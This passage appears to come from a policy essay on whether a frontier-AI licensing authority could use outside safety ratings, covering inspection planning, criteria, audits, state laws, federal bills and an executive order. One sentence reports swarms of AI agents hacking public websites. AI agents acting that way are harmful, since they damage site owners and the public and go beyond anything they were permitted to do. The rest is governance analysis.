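A grade adds less if the authority has already read the documents behind it. Suppose officials think a developer is 80% likely to be fit, and fit developers get good grades twice as often as unfit ones. A good grade should raise their estimate to 89%. But if they have already read the framework and system cards behind the grade, a good grade might be only 1.1 times as likely for a fit developer as for an unfit one, which would raise the estimate to just 81%. Officials who still raised it to 89% would be counting the same documents twice.

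The evidence behind the ratings is more useful than the grades. SaferAI's quotations would help officials find the sentence in which a company reserved the right to ignore its own safety committee. The institute's grading sheets compile lawsuits and policies for nine companies and survey answers from the five that responded. A developer can contest a quotation or correct a date, but it can't do much to challenge a C- when the reviewers and their reasons are confidential.

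The grades could sway officials anyway, and an official who licensed a company with an F could face angry questions from journalists. The authority could reduce the grades' influence by having its staff write a provisional judgment from the evidence before they saw any grades. The pressure from journalists is harder to avoid, but it isn't entirely bad, because an official who disagrees with a well-known rating ought to be able to explain why.

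A developer might also object that the rater is biased. Bias would be a good reason to exclude the rater's opinion, but not a court record the rater cites. The authority would itself have to verify the record and give the developer a chance to respond.

### Deciding what to inspect first

Mistakes in a rating do much less harm if the authority uses it only to plan inspections, and not to decide who loses a licence. If the rating is wrong, inspectors waste some time or find a problem later than they should have. The argument for using ratings this way assumes that the authority can't examine everything at once and that ratings are better than chance at showing where problems are.

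Even so, inspecting the lowest-scoring company first would be a poor plan. That company is Mistral, while the companies with the most capable models, which could do the most damage, tend to have the highest grades. The authority should consider both how dangerous a company's models are and how badly it seems to control them. Ratings provide some information about control, and direct tests of the models would provide better information about danger.

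The authority would also have little need for ratings to choose which companies to inspect, because the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act would fall on only about five. A regulator with a reasonable budget could inspect all of them every year and use the ratings to decide which questions to ask.

The institute's findings suggest some good questions for inspectors. At Google DeepMind, they could ask which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. At xAI, they could ask what happens when a model crosses a threshold, since the reviewers found no procedure connecting thresholds to release decisions. At OpenAI, they could compare the dates of outside tests with the date employees first got access to the model. At Anthropic, they could ask which parts of its framework it has not yet put into practice.

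Companies would learn which areas inspectors check and tidy those up first, so the authority should choose some inspection topics at random. It should also pay particular attention to topics the raters can't see at all, such as the security of model weights. If a company scores zero because the raters lacked evidence, the authority should inspect it rather than refuse it a licence on that basis.

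### Turning a rater's criteria into official ones

An authority could borrow criteria from the ratings without using any scores. It would choose the criteria that seemed sensible, consult the public, and write them into its own rules. The argument for this approach is that raters have already worked out much of what a well-run developer looks like, and an authority starting from nothing would probably do worse.

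A licensing authority would need to rewrite the criteria to test what developers do rather than what their documents say. For example, SaferAI asks whether a company's framework gives internal auditors a role in AI risk. A rule could instead require every licensed developer to have internal auditors who examine decisions about catastrophic risk, report to the board, and keep records that an inspector can read.

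Turning the rating criteria into licence conditions would remove their weights. A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings barely affects a company's SaferAI score, but as a licence condition that promise would be compulsory, and a company couldn't make up for breaking it with excellent risk models.

The main objection to such rules is that nobody knows enough to write them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and says that emerging safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management. Its authors include Robert Trager, one of the institute's reviewers, and Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who worked on SaferAI's study. People close to the ratings therefore accept that much remains unsettled. A rule based on today's best guess could force companies to keep following a bad method after researchers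 had found a better one.

But the paper distinguishes problems that need more science from those where experts agree on what to do and companies haven't done it. An authority could write firm rules for problems where experts agree, such as requiring a board committee on risk, which doesn't depend on solving interpretability. For capability thresholds, the authority could require developers to justify their choices, and could revise that requirement every year.

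Some criteria should never become rules. For example, a state that required developers to endorse the institute's statement on superintelligence to get a licence would be punishing dissent. Consultation should identify such criteria, provided the authority treats the rater as one contributor among many.

The EU's code of practice shows that governments can write their own criteria and still end up close to the raters'. Stelling and colleagues note that some of its provisions resemble their own criteria. Of the four uses, this one seems the most promising, because the authority can publish the criteria, developers can challenge them, and nobody has to trust a score.

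### What current law does instead

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who judges the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect in January 2027 | Attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026, with frameworks and audits required from 2028 | Independent auditors and attorney general |
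| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with duties in force since August 2025 | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced 23 July 2026, pending | Government-licensed verifiers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Pending | A federal assessment programme |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026, voluntary framework not public | Director of the National Security Agency, for models |

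These measures rely mainly on disclosure, audits or government tests. None appears to give outside ratings a role, and none requires a company to hold a general licence to develop frontier AI.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, with audits in Illinois the prominent exception. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that all three use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and that their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only the state attorneys general can enforce the laws, so an injured member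 of the public can't sue under them.

California's fines give safety frameworks more legal weight than they had when SaferAI began grading them, but it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Vague promises are hard to break or enforce, which is a problem for both the attorney general and SaferAI.

Illinois comes closest to what a licensing authority would need to judge a developer's fitness. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor's report must describe its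 methods, any serious departures from the law, and whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The public gets a redacted copy.

This is far more than any rater sees. But the audit has a large gap, because companies still write the frameworks they are audited against. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer with weak standards could follow them perfectly and get an excellent report.

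*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes this criticism more broadly, arguing that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. This is too sweeping, since the EU's code sets criteria for frameworks and ControlAI wants safety requirements for every licence. It describes the American state laws better. In a later blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards. A rater's criteria would be useful in writing those standards.

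### Private verifiers and federal bills

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would impose duties on AI developers that increase with their size, including model cards, risk management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The government would license private verifiers to examine the largest companies. These verifiers would be more like hospital accreditors than raters, because they would have inside access and official approval.

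Independent verification could also be voluntary. Developers could choose a private overseer authorised by the government, and those that met its standard of care would get protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Several overseers could compete, which might produce better methods. But competition might also encourage developers to look for the most lenient overseer, so the government would have to check the overseers' work and withdraw authorisation from careless ones.

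To become a verifier under either system, a nonprofit rater would need security clearance or something like it, staff who could examine internal models, and a way to handle complaints. SaferAI might also have to stop advising the companies it judged.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal prefer a government programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they pressed for a vote in September after swarms of AI agents hacked public websites, and told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

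### The executive order and its trusted partners

Executive Order 14409 allows a great deal of government access but very little openness, which is the opposite problem from the ratings. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which they and the government select together.

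The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing and creates no rights enforceable against the government. In practice, the distinction between the voluntary framework and licensing is less clear. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the informal system is "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because companies can hardly dispute its decisions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model.

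This system does badly when judged by the five parts of a fitness decision. The government makes the decision itself, but the criteria are secret, and the order provides for neither reasons nor an appeal. The raters at least publish their criteria. The government has a better excuse for secrecy, since a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass them, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

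A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* recommends that the standards agency NIST consult the public and then publish the criteria for choosing companies as trusted partners. These partners receive early access to models and need not be developers themselves, but choosing them, like licensing developers, means deciding whom to trust with dangerous AI. The memo warns that without clear criteria the government may favour companies it already knows. It cites a federal cybersecurity partnership from 2021 that never published its membership criteria and drew its first members largely from the biggest cloud and security companies.

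FAS also wants federally funded research centres to test the models. The centres would report that a model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or is "undetermined", and the NSA director would still make the decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Separating testing from decision-making and allowing testers to report that they don't know would suit a licensing authority well.

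### What a rating would need before officials used it

The evidence a rating needs should depend on how it is used. An inspector can follow up a lead from an imperfect scorecard, but a rating that affected whether a company got a licence would need several things that no current rating has.

Raters would first need more access to company information, because a better scoring method can't correct a false document. They would need internal test records, security reports and confidential interviews, which they currently do without, and the power to choose which ones to examine. Illinois's rules on auditors are a good starting point. If a company refused access, the rater should report the refusal separately rather than score it as zero.

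Two or more panels should score the same evidence without seeing each other's grades. If two panels each scored nine companies, the nine differences would give a rough estimate of the margin of error. If those differences had a standard deviation of 0.14, the standard deviation for a single panel would be about 0.1, and a cautious rater might refuse to say whether a company within 0.2 of the threshold was above or below it.

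With a minimum score of 2.0, Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, Google DeepMind would be undetermined, and the other six companies in the institute's index would fail. Averaging the scores of four independent panels would halve the uncertain range, from 1.8–2.2 to 1.9–2.1, but Google DeepMind would still fall within it. Sending someone to examine how the company works would then be more sensible than hiring more panels.

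Agreement among panels wouldn't show that a rating was right, since they could all trust the same misleading report. Ratings should therefore state the error from disagreement among graders separately from the error from gaps in the evidence. For example, an authority should not treat a score of "2.4, with no information on security" as equivalent to a 2.4 based on a full inspection.

A right of reply would catch simpler mistakes. The rater should send each company its draft marks and the evidence behind them, allow a few weeks for corrections, and publish any unresolved disagreement. OpenAI could then have told the institute that it had printed Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column. Companies would also use the process to argue for higher marks, so the rater should publish what it changed and why. Someone who hadn't worked on the original score should hear complaints, and the company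 should still be able to appeal the licensing decision.

The authority would also need to know about the rater's finances, campaigns and advice to companies, and would need a rule for companies that no rater covers. It should keep comparing scores with what its inspectors find, and stop using the rating if companies with good scores turn out to have as many serious problems as the rest.

A rating that met all these conditions would be very close to an audit. It would be slow and expensive, and it would require the company's cooperation. Current ratings are useful partly because they are quick and inexpensive, and because a nonprofit can publish an embarrassing grade without the company's permission. An authority that wanted reliable evidence for licences would probably do better to commission audits and leave the raters free to criticise both the companies and the authority.
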